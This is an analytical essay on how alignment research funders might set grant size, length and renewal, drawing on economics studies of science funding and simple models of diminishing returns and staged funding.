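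These low values depend heavily on a few people. When Mongeon and colleagues removed 60 outliers from the 3,142 researchers in the natural sciences and engineering, b for papers rose from 0.321 to 0.924. For papers in the most-cited tenth, a similar cut raised b from 0.242 to 1.22, which means increasing returns. The full sample also includes about 2,600 researchers who had no grants. Zero has no logarithm, so some small number must have replaced it, and the slope depends on which number.

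A rougher comparison avoids both problems. The 20 best-funded researchers in health received about 27 times as much funding as the others and published about 6 times as much, which implies a b of 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.44 in the natural sciences and engineering and 0.85 in the social sciences. Even these figures may be too low, because most of the 60 best-funded researchers were older and held important administrative posts. Some may have applied for grants in name only while younger colleagues did the research.

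### More papers in weaker journals

Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018) used much finer data in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, a preliminary paper on 240 researchers at one small, very selective American university. The university's accounts showed which doctoral students and postdocs each grant paid, so the team credited a grant with the papers its leader wrote with those people in the same year or the next two. They also compared each researcher's better-funded and worse-funded years, which removes lasting differences in ability between researchers.

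Ten per cent more funding was associated with 3.3 per cent more papers, so b was 0.33. The average impact factor of the journals, which measures how often their papers are cited, fell by 1.1 per cent, an elasticity of −0.11. Comparisons between different researchers had given elasticities of 0.44 for the number of papers and +0.13 for journal quality. Part of the apparent benefit of large grants, and all of the apparent gain in quality, was therefore due to which researchers received them.

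The number of papers weighted by journal quality has an elasticity of 0.33 − 0.11, or 0.22, because elasticities add when quantities multiply. This implies more steeply diminishing returns to large grants than the paper count alone, but it probably overstates them, because many projects take longer than three years to produce their best work and comparing one year with another misses the later work. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in education awards, where average citations per paper fell by about 12 to 15 in the three National Science Foundation divisions with a statistically clear decline.

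Mairesse and colleagues then simulated splitting a researcher's $500,000 a year among several grants. With two equal grants, the researcher publishes 2.9 papers a year in journals with an average impact factor of about 1.3. Five equal grants yield 4.5 papers, but the impact factor drops to 1.0. Nine equal grants yield no more papers than five, and the impact factor falls to 0.8. One grant of $475,000 plus one of $25,000 yields 3.4 papers and an impact factor of 2.5. Mairesse and colleagues suspect that researchers feel obliged to produce at least one paper for every grant, whatever its size.

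All these simulations divide one person's funding. They give funders a reason not to expect an independent alignment researcher to live on several small awards at once, each with its own reports and expected result, but not a reason to avoid small grants to people who would otherwise have no funding.

### Reviews, later studies and group size

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which compared grant size with scientific performance. Seventeen of the 19 found no effect, a negative effect, or returns that level off or diminish above some threshold. The other two found better performance with larger grants but did not look for a point at which the gains shrink.

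The count of 17 out of 19 adds less to the evidence above than it seems to, because the 17 include both Canadian studies. The count also combines findings of "no effect" with findings of "diminishing returns above a threshold", although returns can increase up to a threshold and diminish after it. The thresholds vary widely. One analysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found only modest gains once a laboratory had $250,000 to $300,000 a year, and falling output above $750,000 a year. Another found diminishing returns only above $4.5 million, but that figure is for a whole project, which explains part of the gap.

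NIH has twice tried to act on such findings. In 2017 it proposed limiting each researcher to the equivalent of three standard grants, which would have affected about 3 per cent of researchers and paid for some 900 new grants. It dropped the plan within about a month, after famous scientists and universities protested. According to Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?*, NIH has now proposed a limit of perhaps four, three or two grants. The organisation also wants to spread money more widely, but objects that the evidence is correlational and relies on counts of papers and citations, which are poor proxies for discoveries. It suggests that NIH randomly assign some applications to a track that favours people with one grant or none, then compare the results.

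Group size shows a similar pattern. Aagaard and colleagues cite several studies in which small and medium-sized teams, averaging five to eight people, were the most productive. Leaders of larger groups can spend nearly all their time on applications and administration. Small teams also tend to write more disruptive papers, but Good Science Project points out that breakthroughs still have to be developed. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin was of little use until Howard Florey and others had spent years on clinical trials and manufacturing.

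Duan's *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* (2022) is one of the few studies to find increasing returns. It covers 739 Chinese grants from 2011 in physics, geography and management. Duan drew a frontier through the most productive projects in each field and used it to estimate whether adding money or staff would increase output more or less than proportionally. Physics grants were already too large, at about 658,000 yuan compared with an optimum of around 600,000, and their teams had seven people when four would have been enough. Geography grants could have been slightly larger. In management, more than 65 per cent of projects would have gained more than proportionally from extra people, though not from extra money. Duan left out projects that published nothing. The largest grant in each field was less than twice the smallest, so the results apply only to a narrow range of sizes.

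### Ability, top-ups and minimum scale

More able people tend to get more money, which makes b look higher than it is. Correcting for this selection effect strengthens the case for small grants. But differences in ability give a funder a reason to make some grants larger than others. In the scaling model, the best way to divide a budget is to give each person an amount proportional to a^(1/(1−b)). Someone twice as productive should get 2.8 times as much money if b is 0.33, and 32 times as much if b is 0.8.

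Researchers may differ greatly in how productively they use money and time. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents for a dollar of funding and $68 for one hour less of administration. Professors who expect to use money well should offer more for it, so Bertolotti and colleagues use the answers to estimate how productive professors believe they are. Within a major field, professors at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive by this measure as those at the 10th. The paper also estimates that allocating the existing money and time better could raise total output by about 160 per cent. It treats both figures as upper bounds because they rest on hypothetical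 choices and researchers' opinions of themselves.

A funder can get this gain only if it can identify productive researchers. Fortin and Currie found that past impact predicted later impact far better than changes in funding did, so a track record helps. Most early-stage alignment researchers don't have one, and expert ratings of them agree poorly, as the MATS figures showed.

The second objection concerns funding from other sources. Suppose a university pays $150,000 a year for a professor's salary and laboratory, and output is exactly proportional to total resources, so there are no diminishing returns. A $10,000 grant brings the total to $160,000, and a $100,000 grant brings it to $250,000. The larger grant is ten times the size of the smaller one but goes with only 1.56 times the output. An analyst who counted only the grants would calculate b as 0.19.

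In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) matched 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine with later papers and counted keywords whose use was growing unusually fast. Researchers with larger grants produced more of these keywords, but grants under 5 million yen (about $45,000 at the exchange rates of the time) produced the most per yen. Much of this result is probably because the grants top up existing support. They do not pay the lead researcher's salary, yet the study divided everything a researcher published in the six years after an award by the size of that award. A professor with a tiny grant would score well on this measure even if the grant had no effect. The study also left out papers by other members of the funded teams, which makes large grants look less productive.

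The estimated effect of a grant depends on how much other support scientists have. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied all applications to NIH for postdoctoral fellowships and standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. Either award led to about one additional paper over five years, an increase of 20 per cent for postdocs and 7 per cent for research grant winners. The grant winners would therefore have written about 14 papers without the money. According to the published version (2011), the research grant was worth roughly $1.7 million. One additional paper is a small return on that sum, but many unsuccessful applicants must have found funding elsewhere.

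Younger researchers seem to depend more on each grant. *The Impact Of NSF Support For Basic Research In Economics* estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 for young economists, well above most of the Canadian figures. An independent alignment researcher with no salary probably resembles these young economists more than a well-funded senior academic in Québec.

| Study | Researchers | Output | b |
|---|---|---|---|
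| Fortin and Currie | 374 Canadian scientists | Papers | 0.39–0.84 |
| Fortin and Currie | 374 Canadian scientists | Highly cited papers | 0.22–0.43 |
| Mongeon and colleagues | 12,720 in Québec | Papers | 0.19–0.32 (0.40–0.92 without outliers) |
| Mongeon and colleagues | 12,720 in Québec | Highly cited papers | 0.08–0.24 (0.38–1.22 without outliers) |
| Mairesse and colleagues | 240 at one US university | Papers | 0.33 |
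| *The Impact Of NSF Support For Basic Research In Economics* | Young US economists | Papers, adjusted for quality | About 0.7 |

Some work also has a minimum scale. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and large databases as examples, and argues that small groups often lack the critical mass at which scientists start to build on one another's results. Resolution makes the same argument for putting its theorists in one organisation. The Canadian studies can hardly test for a minimum scale, because a separate foundation pays for major equipment in Canada and both studies left its grants out of their funding totals. Their values of b therefore don't reflect the spending most likely to have a minimum scale.

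### Fixed costs and the best grant size

Taken literally, the scaling model implies that if b is below 1, a funder with $1 million should make a million grants of one dollar, because n^(1−b) keeps growing with n. But a one-dollar grant can't support research, because each grant has a fixed cost, k, which covers the application, the reports and the time it takes to get up to speed. Mairesse and colleagues cite a 2007 report that American academics with federal grants spent 42 per cent of their research time applying for and administering them.

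With a fixed cost, a grant of size F produces a × (F − k)^b. A budget B pays for B/F grants, so total output is

aB × (F − k)^b / F

A funder can choose F to make this as large as possible. Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to F and setting the result to zero gives b/(F − k) = 1/F. Multiplying out gives bF = F − k, and therefore

F = k / (1 − b)

If k is $40,000, the best grant size is about $60,000 at b = 0.33 and $200,000 at b = 0.8. These values of k and b are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for alignment grants. At the same k, twelve $100,000 grants produce about 4.5 times as much as a single $1.2 million grant if b is 0.33, but only 1.1 times as much if b is 0.8.

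The table shows output per dollar at different grant sizes as a share of output per dollar at the best size, with k set to $40,000.

| Grant size | b = 0.33 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 95% | 44% |
| $60,000 | 100% | 63% |
| $100,000 | 86% | 91% |
| $200,000 | 60% | 100% |
| $400,000 | 39% | 96% |
| $1.2 million | 19% | 81% |

A funder that doesn't know which value of b is right would do well to choose a grant of about $100,000, which would lose at most 14 per cent. A $60,000 grant would lose 37 per cent if b were 0.8, and a $200,000 grant would lose 40 per cent if b were 0.33.

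At the best grant size, the fixed cost takes up a share 1 − b of the grant, which is two-thirds of a $60,000 grant at b = 0.33. Halving the fixed cost k halves the best grant size and raises total output by 59 per cent at b = 0.33, or by 15 per cent at b = 0.8. Shorter forms and lighter reporting could therefore raise output more than a better choice of grant size.

If the funder also spends c on reviewing and managing each grant, the best size becomes (k + bc)/(1 − b). With c at $10,000, this is about $65,000 at b = 0.33 and $240,000 at b = 0.8.

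### Computing and AI agents

The grants in these studies paid largely for people, such as doctoral students, postdocs and technicians. A growing share of the cost of alignment work now goes to computing and to AI agents that write code and run experiments. Anthropic's four-month fellowships include computing worth as much as a small grant.

Agents could raise b. Bertolotti and colleagues model research output as depending on money and the researcher's time, with output doubling when both double. A funder can double the money but not the hours in a researcher's week, so returns to money alone diminish. If agents can do work that used to take up the researcher's hours, money can substitute for time and b moves towards 1. With k at $40,000, the best grant would rise from $200,000 at b = 0.8 to $400,000 at 0.9 and $800,000 at 0.95. Fortin and Currie's estimates of b had standard errors of 0.11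 to 0.21, so a study of that size could not distinguish these values of b.

The researcher still has to choose the questions, check the agents' results and decide what to believe. A person who supervises twenty agents may end up like the head of a large laboratory who has become a full-time manager. As long as good judgement is scarce, b should stay below 1, and extra money will achieve more by funding a second capable person than by buying more agents for the first.

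k could rise or fall. Agents can shorten the time it takes to learn a codebase, set up an experiment or write a proposal. If they cut k to $20,000 while raising b to 0.9, the best grant is $200,000, the same as with k at $40,000 and b at 0.8. But some experiments need a large training run before they give any result. If that run costs $100,000, k rises from $40,000 to $140,000, and the best grant is about $210,000 at b = 0.33 and $700,000 at b = 0.8.

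The best grant size should therefore vary with the kind of alignment work, as Duan found it did between physics and geography. A theorist needs little computing. Someone who tests existing models through a paid service may need only a few hundred dollars of credits, like many recipients of BlueDot's rapid grants. A researcher who trains models needs much more. A funder could also pay for computing separately, through a shared cluster or a pool of credits, much as a separate foundation in Canada pays for equipment. Training runs would then no longer add to each grant's fixed cost, and stipends could stay small.

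A company that gives away computing credits could measure the returns to computing quite cheaply by approving applicants as usual, then randomly giving half of them $10,000 in credits and the other half $50,000. The second group should produce about 1.7 times as much as the first if b is 0.33, and about 3.6 times as much if b is 0.8. Recipients would need to report any other computing they had, because unreported top-ups would again make b look too low.

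## Grant length and willingness to take risks

Some funders lengthen their grants because they expect researchers with more time to attempt harder problems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American biomedical charity, gave this reason when it extended its awards from five years to seven. Myers and Tham quote NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, expressing similar hopes. There is a good theoretical case for the idea, but the evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from professors, who usually keep a salary when a grant ends.

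### Why explorers need room to fail

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, compares exploitation, which means repeating a familiar method with a known chance of success, with exploration, which means trying a new one. The new method is more likely to fail at first but, if it succeeds, will probably beat the familiar one from then on.

Suppose a researcher has time for two projects, one after the other. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method either always works or never works, and the researcher thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that it works. After a success with the new method, the researcher uses it again. After a failure, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. The expected number of successes is

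familiar method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

new method first: 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025

The new method is the better choice, even though the first project will probably fail. But if the funder stops paying after a failed first project, the familiar method becomes the better choice, with 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 expected successes against 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 for the new one. A researcher who mainly wants to keep the grant has even more reason to choose the familiar method, because it offers a 50 per cent chance of a second project, compared with 35 per cent for the new one.

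More time makes less promising ideas worth trying. With n projects in a row, no cut-off, and a chance q that the new method works, exploring is worthwhile if

qn + (1 − q)(n − 1)/2 ≥ n/2, which simplifies to q ≥ 1/(n + 1)

If each project takes six months, a method is worth trying on a six-month grant only if it has at least an even chance of working. For a one-year grant the chance must be at least one in three, and for a three-year grant one in seven. These figures assume that a single attempt settles whether the method works, and that the researcher ignores anything after the grant. Manso adds that a team should explore more than a person working alone, because everyone can use what one member discovers. The same applies to a research field, so a funder may want more exploration than its recipients would choose.

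A funder usually can't see which method a researcher is using, but the pattern of results gives some clues. In the two-project example, the chances are:

| First project, second project | Familiar method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 35% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 0% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 32.5% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 32.5% |

A success followed by a failure can only come from the familiar method, whereas two failures are more likely to come from someone who tried the new one. Manso therefore finds that a funder that wants exploration should pay nothing extra for early success but reward later success, including success after a failure. It should pay for early failure only if early failure is stronger evidence of exploration than two successes. In the example, two successes are 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar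 one, and an early failure is only 1.3 times as likely, so the funder does better to reward two successes.

Tolerating failure also protects researchers who fail because they do no work. The threat of losing the grant discourages idleness but also pushes people towards familiar methods. Which effect is stronger depends on how much harder or less pleasant researchers find the new work. Researchers who would rather explore anyway need little protection from failure, and the threat may even be useful.

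Manso also shows that a series of short contracts can't fully replace a long-term commitment. If the funder rewards success in the first period, researchers choose the familiar method, and if it rewards failure, they may do nothing. Researchers also need prompt feedback, because they can't abandon a bad method until they know it has failed.

The model only partly resembles a research grant, which pays in advance regardless of the results. The reward for success is usually a job, a reputation or another grant. Manso's *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) gives tenure as an example of an arrangement that protects people when they fail. It also describes a laboratory experiment by Manso and Florian Ederer in which participants managed a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. Those whose pay ignored early losses and rewarded later profits explored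 more than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay.

### Howard Hughes awards and NIH grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, knowing that the funding would end if it produced no strong data in time. The project worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

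Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso open *Incentives and Creativity* (2009; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2011) with this story because they suspect that most scientists in Capecchi's position would have taken the advice. They compared scientists on standard NIH grants (R01s) with scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute on terms much closer to Manso's recommendations.

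| | Standard NIH grant | Hughes award |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 3 to 5 years | 5 years |
| What it funds | A project with set deliverables | A person, who may change direction |
| First renewal | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| If the funder does not renew | Money stops | Money tapers off over two years |
| Feedback | Limited | Detailed, from leading scientists |

The study compared 73 Hughes investigators who began their awards between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. Hughes investigators already had better records when they were chosen, averaging 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1 per cent compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore dropped people in either group who had no real counterpart in the other, which left 69 Hughes investigators and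 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled Hughes investigators, then compared how much each group's output changed after the awards began.

Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers than this comparison predicts. They published 55 per cent more papers among the most-cited 5 per cent and 97 per cent more among the most-cited 1 per cent. They also moved into newer topics, repeated fewer of their earlier keywords and drew citations from a wider range of journals.

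Azoulay and colleagues also counted "flops", meaning papers that ranked below the scientist's least-cited paper from before the award. Hughes investigators had 31 to 37 per cent more flops, depending on how the analysis weighted the prize winners. But the weighting that gives 31 per cent also gives 26 per cent more papers overall, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly rose. With the same weighting, the share in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about half. The evidence for more successes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for more failures, though scientists may never have published anything from their worst failures.

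The two groups' output stayed close for about three years after the awards began, so an evaluation at that point would have found almost no gain. Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

None of this isolates the effect of length, because the awards differed in nearly every other way. Hughes investigators had much more money. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists, so the extra money could explain much of the increase in output, though it explains the change in topics less easily. They were also free to drop a failing project at once, which a long grant for a fixed project would not have allowed. Comparing awards of different lengths within the Hughes programme would not isolate the effect either. First awards ran for three, five or seven years depending entirely on academic rank, so the comparison would mostly show how junior professors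 differ from senior ones.

The other difficulty is selection. The Hughes panel may be good at spotting scientists who are about to branch out, in which case the award has less effect than it seems to. Azoulay and colleagues answer that similar panels chose the prize winners, and that scientists can't apply for a Hughes award because their universities nominate them. These points make it less likely that selection explains the whole difference, but Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that it still could.

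### A randomised survey of professors

A funder could separate the effects of grant length and size by assigning both at random. Since that would be very expensive with real grants, Myers and Tham used hypothetical grants instead. They emailed about 132,000 American professors between October 2022 and March 2023 and used answers from 4,175 who did research. The response rate was about 3 per cent, but respondents and non-respondents had similar funding and publication records.

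Each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length drawn at random. The money could pay for any research, and the professor could not extend the deadline. Professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five. The table gives the share who chose each change and the average percentage-point change in that share from doubling the grant's length or size.

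| Change | Share choosing it | Twice as long | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

With ten effects in the table, one or two could look real by chance. After Myers and Tham adjusted for this, only three remained clear. Longer grants and larger grants each made professors less concerned with speed, and larger grants made them more likely to expand existing work. The finding that smaller grants encourage new directions was no longer clear after the adjustment, though it would make sense if a new idea is cheap to try but hard to scale up because it needs specialised staff.

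Longer grants did not make the average professor more willing to take risks. Myers and Tham then used a machine-learning method to look for groups that responded differently, and found that tenure was the best predictor. Doubling the grant length raised the chance of choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Since the average effect was close to zero, longer grants either had no effect on untenured professors' risk-taking or made them slightly more cautious. The tenure result needs confirmation because it came from a search across many characteristics, but it is consistent with the Hughes study, whose scientists had tenure or were close to it.

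All these effects are small. Funders seldom change a grant's size or length by more than 15 to 30 per cent, and a change that large would shift any of the choices by only one or two percentage points.

A second question asked how much money professors would give up for more time. Each saw a shorter grant, on average 3.5 years and $782,000, and said how much a longer one would have to pay to be equally attractive. The longer grant averaged eight years, and the average answer was $607,000. Myers and Tham fitted the answers to a simple formula in which a grant of amount A and length D is worth

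A^γ × D^(1−γ)

They estimated γ at 0.77, which means that a 1 per cent increase in money was worth more than three times as much to professors as a 1 per cent increase in time. For a grant of average size, professors would give up about $50,000 for one more year, though the exact figure depends on how the analysis treats extreme answers. For the median university grant of $300,000 over three years, the formula gives about $25,000 for a fourth year.

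Professors who disliked risk valued longer grants more. Longer grants could therefore attract applicants who are more cautious, while encouraging some winners to be bolder. Myers and Tham think changes in who applies are likely to matter more than changes in how the winners work.

The survey measures intentions, and professors' answers had no consequences for them. Each professor decided what "riskier" meant. Professors also had to pick exactly two changes, so the survey can detect a shift in priorities but not a general increase in ambition. Myers and Tham presented an earlier version of the paper in July 2023, which left out the humanities and reached the same main conclusions. They revised the paper that December, and it still seems to be a preprint.

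### Researchers without tenure

Few early-stage alignment researchers have tenure or similar job security. If they respond as untenured professors did, a funder that lengthens its grants from one year to two should expect slower work and no increase in risk-taking.

But they differ from untenured professors, whose contracts and tenure reviews have their own dates that a longer grant doesn't change. An independent researcher on a stipend has no other employer, so the job ends when the grant ends. A longer grant gives them more time before they need something to show, much as a later tenure review would for a professor. In the example above, going from six months to two years allows four projects instead of one and lowers the chance of success each one needs from one in two to one in five. Grant length could therefore matter more to independent researchers than to any group in the survey, though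 nobody seems to have tested this.

The amount of grant money professors would give up for more time is an even poorer guide to what independent researchers would give up. A professor can spread the same money over another year because the university pays most of the salary. An independent researcher who spreads $100,000 over two years instead of one has half as much to live on each year, so a longer stipend has to be larger to provide the same annual income.

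Forecasts of AI progress also affect how much researchers value time. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, on why people who expect advanced AI within two years may not want to write papers. A five-year grant would probably matter little to them.

An alignment funder could run a version of the survey cheaply by adding a question to its application form. The funder would ask half the applicants what they would work on with six months of funding, and the other half what they would work on with two years. About 385 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who choose a riskier project. The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications, so one large call might be enough. Detecting a five-point rise would take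 about four times as many people.

### Small grants that allow for failure

Short grants can also support risky work. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme awards grants of up to two years, partly by lottery. These grants are much smaller than those from the fund's ordinary schemes and usually shorter. The programme tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure. The fund's scientific board checks that each idea is plausible and risky enough before the proposal goes to the programme's jury. Applicants are anonymous at first, which helps people with short track records.

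Vingre, who worked on the evaluation for the consultancy Technopolis, reports that applicants' past citations mattered less to funding decisions under the lottery than under ordinary project funding, while signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work mattered more. Citations to the resulting papers also varied significantly more than citations to papers from the fund's other grants. A funder should expect this wider spread from riskier projects, since some fail and others do unusually well.

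Most applicants thought their project might well not succeed as planned. About a quarter of the winners did miss their aims, but they could usually still publish new methods, unexpected findings or results from the approach they had switched to. In interviews, researchers said they felt less pressure than usual to make a speculative idea look safe.

These results don't show that people can work on anything for two years without harming their careers. Researchers who had published nothing may have been less willing to talk about it. Vingre also suggests that the programme may simply have supported a kind of risk that is easy to publish. Many applicants were early or mid-career, but the evaluation did not test whether they were more or less willing to take risks than senior researchers.

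1000 Ideas and the Hughes awards are almost opposites in size and length, yet both seem to have produced more varied results than ordinary grants. Both tolerate failure and give researchers some freedom to change direction. This fits Manso's argument that protection from early failure matters more than grant length. This evidence is only suggestive, because both programmes also choose their recipients differently from ordinary funders.

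The Austrian terms are easier for an alignment funder to copy. The Alignment Project's grants are already about as short, but if a monthly payment depends on a positive result, a researcher whose idea fails could lose income within weeks. The funder could avoid this by setting milestones that researchers can meet even with a negative result, such as a decision by the fourth month on whether to continue.

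### Whether safety funding discourages ambition

In May 2026 Dan Braun, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), complained on the forum LessWrong that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Braun wanted the median AI safety researcher to choose much more ambitious problems and praised people whose bold projects had not paid off. Braun considered work ambitious if it tried to solve fundamental problems whose solutions would greatly improve people's ability to control AI. Examples included the theory of deep learning, agent foundations and some interpretability work.

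One person replied that Braun was right about jobs, since AI companies steer their staff towards current problems, but not about funding. They were glad that ARC had tried its theoretical approach but could not think of any ambitious direction that deserved stronger incentives. They also argued that interpretability had probably harmed the field by drawing people away from better work, and that its grand aims had made the research worse. Another person warned that ambitious researchers tend to ignore interesting results that they can't yet scale up.

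Braun then clarified that ambitious researchers could get funding. The complaint was that they give up perhaps nine-tenths of what a company would pay them. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said the funder had made about $40 million in grants over the previous year to people who use mathematics to seek stronger guarantees of safety and who know the alignment literature well. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in a year. The grantmaker counted only grants that came to mind quickly and said the total did not settle the argument. It leaves out other kinds of ambitious work, and it can't include the Resolution grant, whose base alone is $108 million.

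Total spending doesn't address Braun's narrower point that grantmakers find it hard to judge proposals without short-term milestones, especially from people with no track record. One person replied that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate such proposals, and many of them are busy and prefer their own approaches. Braun said that leading interpretability researchers could review many more proposals than funders send them. If so, funders could improve their decisions fairly easily by consulting these researchers more often, at least in interpretability.

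Another person thought the higher bar for ambitious projects was reasonable, because good ambitious research is harder than good incremental research and the people most drawn to it often have the least experience. Someone replied that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and should not be much more ambitious. Braun agreed that narrow projects are valuable, especially for new researchers, because they quickly show whether the work is going well.

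## Renewal and staged funding

Under staged funding, a funder makes a short first grant and then gives more money to the people whose early results look good. This lets it try more people and stop paying for work that is going badly. But it has to judge the work after a few months, when promising and hopeless projects can look much the same. Some alignment funders have staged their support informally by making a series of small grants to the same person, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with the researcher Alexander Turner.

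### The option to stop

Venture capitalists rarely give a startup all its money at once. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) explain why in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, using the example of a startup that needs $11 million and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $1 billion. Its average value is $10 million, so an investor who has to commit all the money in advance should turn it down.

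Suppose the investor can pay for an experiment first. The experiment has a 10 per cent chance of giving good news, which would mean the startup has a 10 per cent chance of success. Bad news would mean it has no chance. After good news, the investor pays $11 million for something worth $100 million on average, a gain of $89 million. After bad news, the investor doesn't invest. The experiment is therefore worth 10 per cent of $89 million, or $8.9 million. If it costs less than that, the investor should pay for it, even though investing in the startup without it would be a bad bet.

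All of this value comes from the right to stop, so an experiment that left the odds of success unchanged would be worth nothing. The cost of the experiment also affects who gets funded. After Amazon's rented computing made it cheaper to start software and internet companies, investors in those industries backed younger founders and fewer people who had started companies before. AI agents could similarly help untested alignment researchers by making a first experiment cheaper. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf add that money then moves towards fields where early tests are cheap, regardless of how important those fields are to society, and suggest that this may be why biotechnology and clean energy have been short of capital.

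Staging can also hurt projects that go well, because the money for the next stage may no longer be available. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2014) shows that investors can protect a company by paying more in advance, but then they give up some of their ability to stop funding it. Alignment researchers face this risk too, since the Long-Term Future Fund has closed and a second round of the Alignment Project now looks unlikely. A funder that plans renewals should set the money aside when it makes the first grants.

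### Small first awards and large second ones

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme stages its grants to companies. In 2013, a firm could compete for up to $150,000 from the Department of Energy to test an idea over about nine months. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million over two years.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used a regression discontinuity to study the first award, comparing firms on either side of a cut-off that officials did not know when they ranked the applicants. The first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent according to a 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. It also increased patents and revenue.

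Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, compares the two awards using patents weighted by how often later patents cite them. Winners of the first award went on to have about 2.5 times as many weighted patents as similar applicants who lost, although the increase is about 30 per cent in a simpler model. The second award, nearly seven times as large, roughly doubled weighted patents but had no clear effect on employment, pay or revenue.

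In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 first awards and $112 million on 111 second awards. Moving the second-award money to first awards would have paid for about 750 more of them. Howell estimates that this would have increased the programme's effect on patents about 2.5 times, but does not recommend it. Some firms may apply only because they hope for the second award, and firms at the second stage may be selling a product instead of patenting. The evidence on second awards is also weaker, because each competition had too few applicants to compare those just above and just below the cut-off. Howell instead compared all winners with all losers. If officials chose the better firms, this comparison would overstate the effect of second awards, so that bias can't explain why the measured effect was so small.

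Who applied explains part of it. About 37 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for a second award, including many of the most successful. Among firms that raised venture capital within two years, 55 per cent did not apply. In the NBER summary *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell attributes this to rules that excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or sold more than half their shares to investors.

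Alignment funders could lose strong people at renewal. Someone who has had a good six months may get a job offer from an AI company, and someone who has found a better question may not want to continue the old project. Funders should let people change direction when they renew and should not count every departure as a failure.

A European scheme modelled on the American one shows that a first grant can also be too small. The EU's SME Instrument let firms apply directly for €0.5 million to €2.5 million. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) found that these large grants raised citation-weighted patents by 15 to 31 per cent and more than doubled the chance of attracting private investors. The scheme also offered separate €50,000 grants for testing an idea, but these had no effect on firms' performance and the EU has since dropped them. Santoleri and colleagues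 think they were too small and too far from a finished product. Howell's results therefore don't show that large grants work badly, since the firms that received large grants in that study had already had a small one.

Firms that the European experts judged worthy of funding but the budget could not cover received a certificate of quality, which did not improve their later performance. Howell also concluded that the American awards worked by paying for prototypes that firms could show to investors, rather than by certifying the firms' quality. A first alignment grant may work similarly, by giving a newcomer a result to show other funders.

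### Two ways to spend $1.2 million

Suppose a funder has $1.2 million for newcomers to alignment research, and one applicant in ten is strong. Under Plan A, it gives ten people $120,000 each for 18 months. Under Plan B, it gives twenty people $40,000 each for six months, then renews five of them for a year at $80,000 each. Both plans pay each person at a rate of $80,000 a year and fund 180 months of work in total.

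Plan A funds one strong person for the full 18 months, on average. Plan B starts with two. If the six-month results identify strong people perfectly, the funder renews both. If the results are pure noise, each has a one in four chance of renewal, so only 0.5 strong people on average get the full 18 months. With p as a strong person's chance of renewal, Plan B is better if

20 × 0.1 × p > 10 × 0.1, which simplifies to p > 0.5

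The share of strong applicants cancels out, so the answer would be the same if one in five were strong.

Early results don't have to be very informative for p to reach one half. The table assumes that six-month results follow a bell curve and that strong people's results are higher on average. The correlation is between those results and whether a person is strong.

| Correlation | Strong person's chance of renewal | Strong people who get the full 18 months |
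|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.7 |
| 0.23 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.0 |

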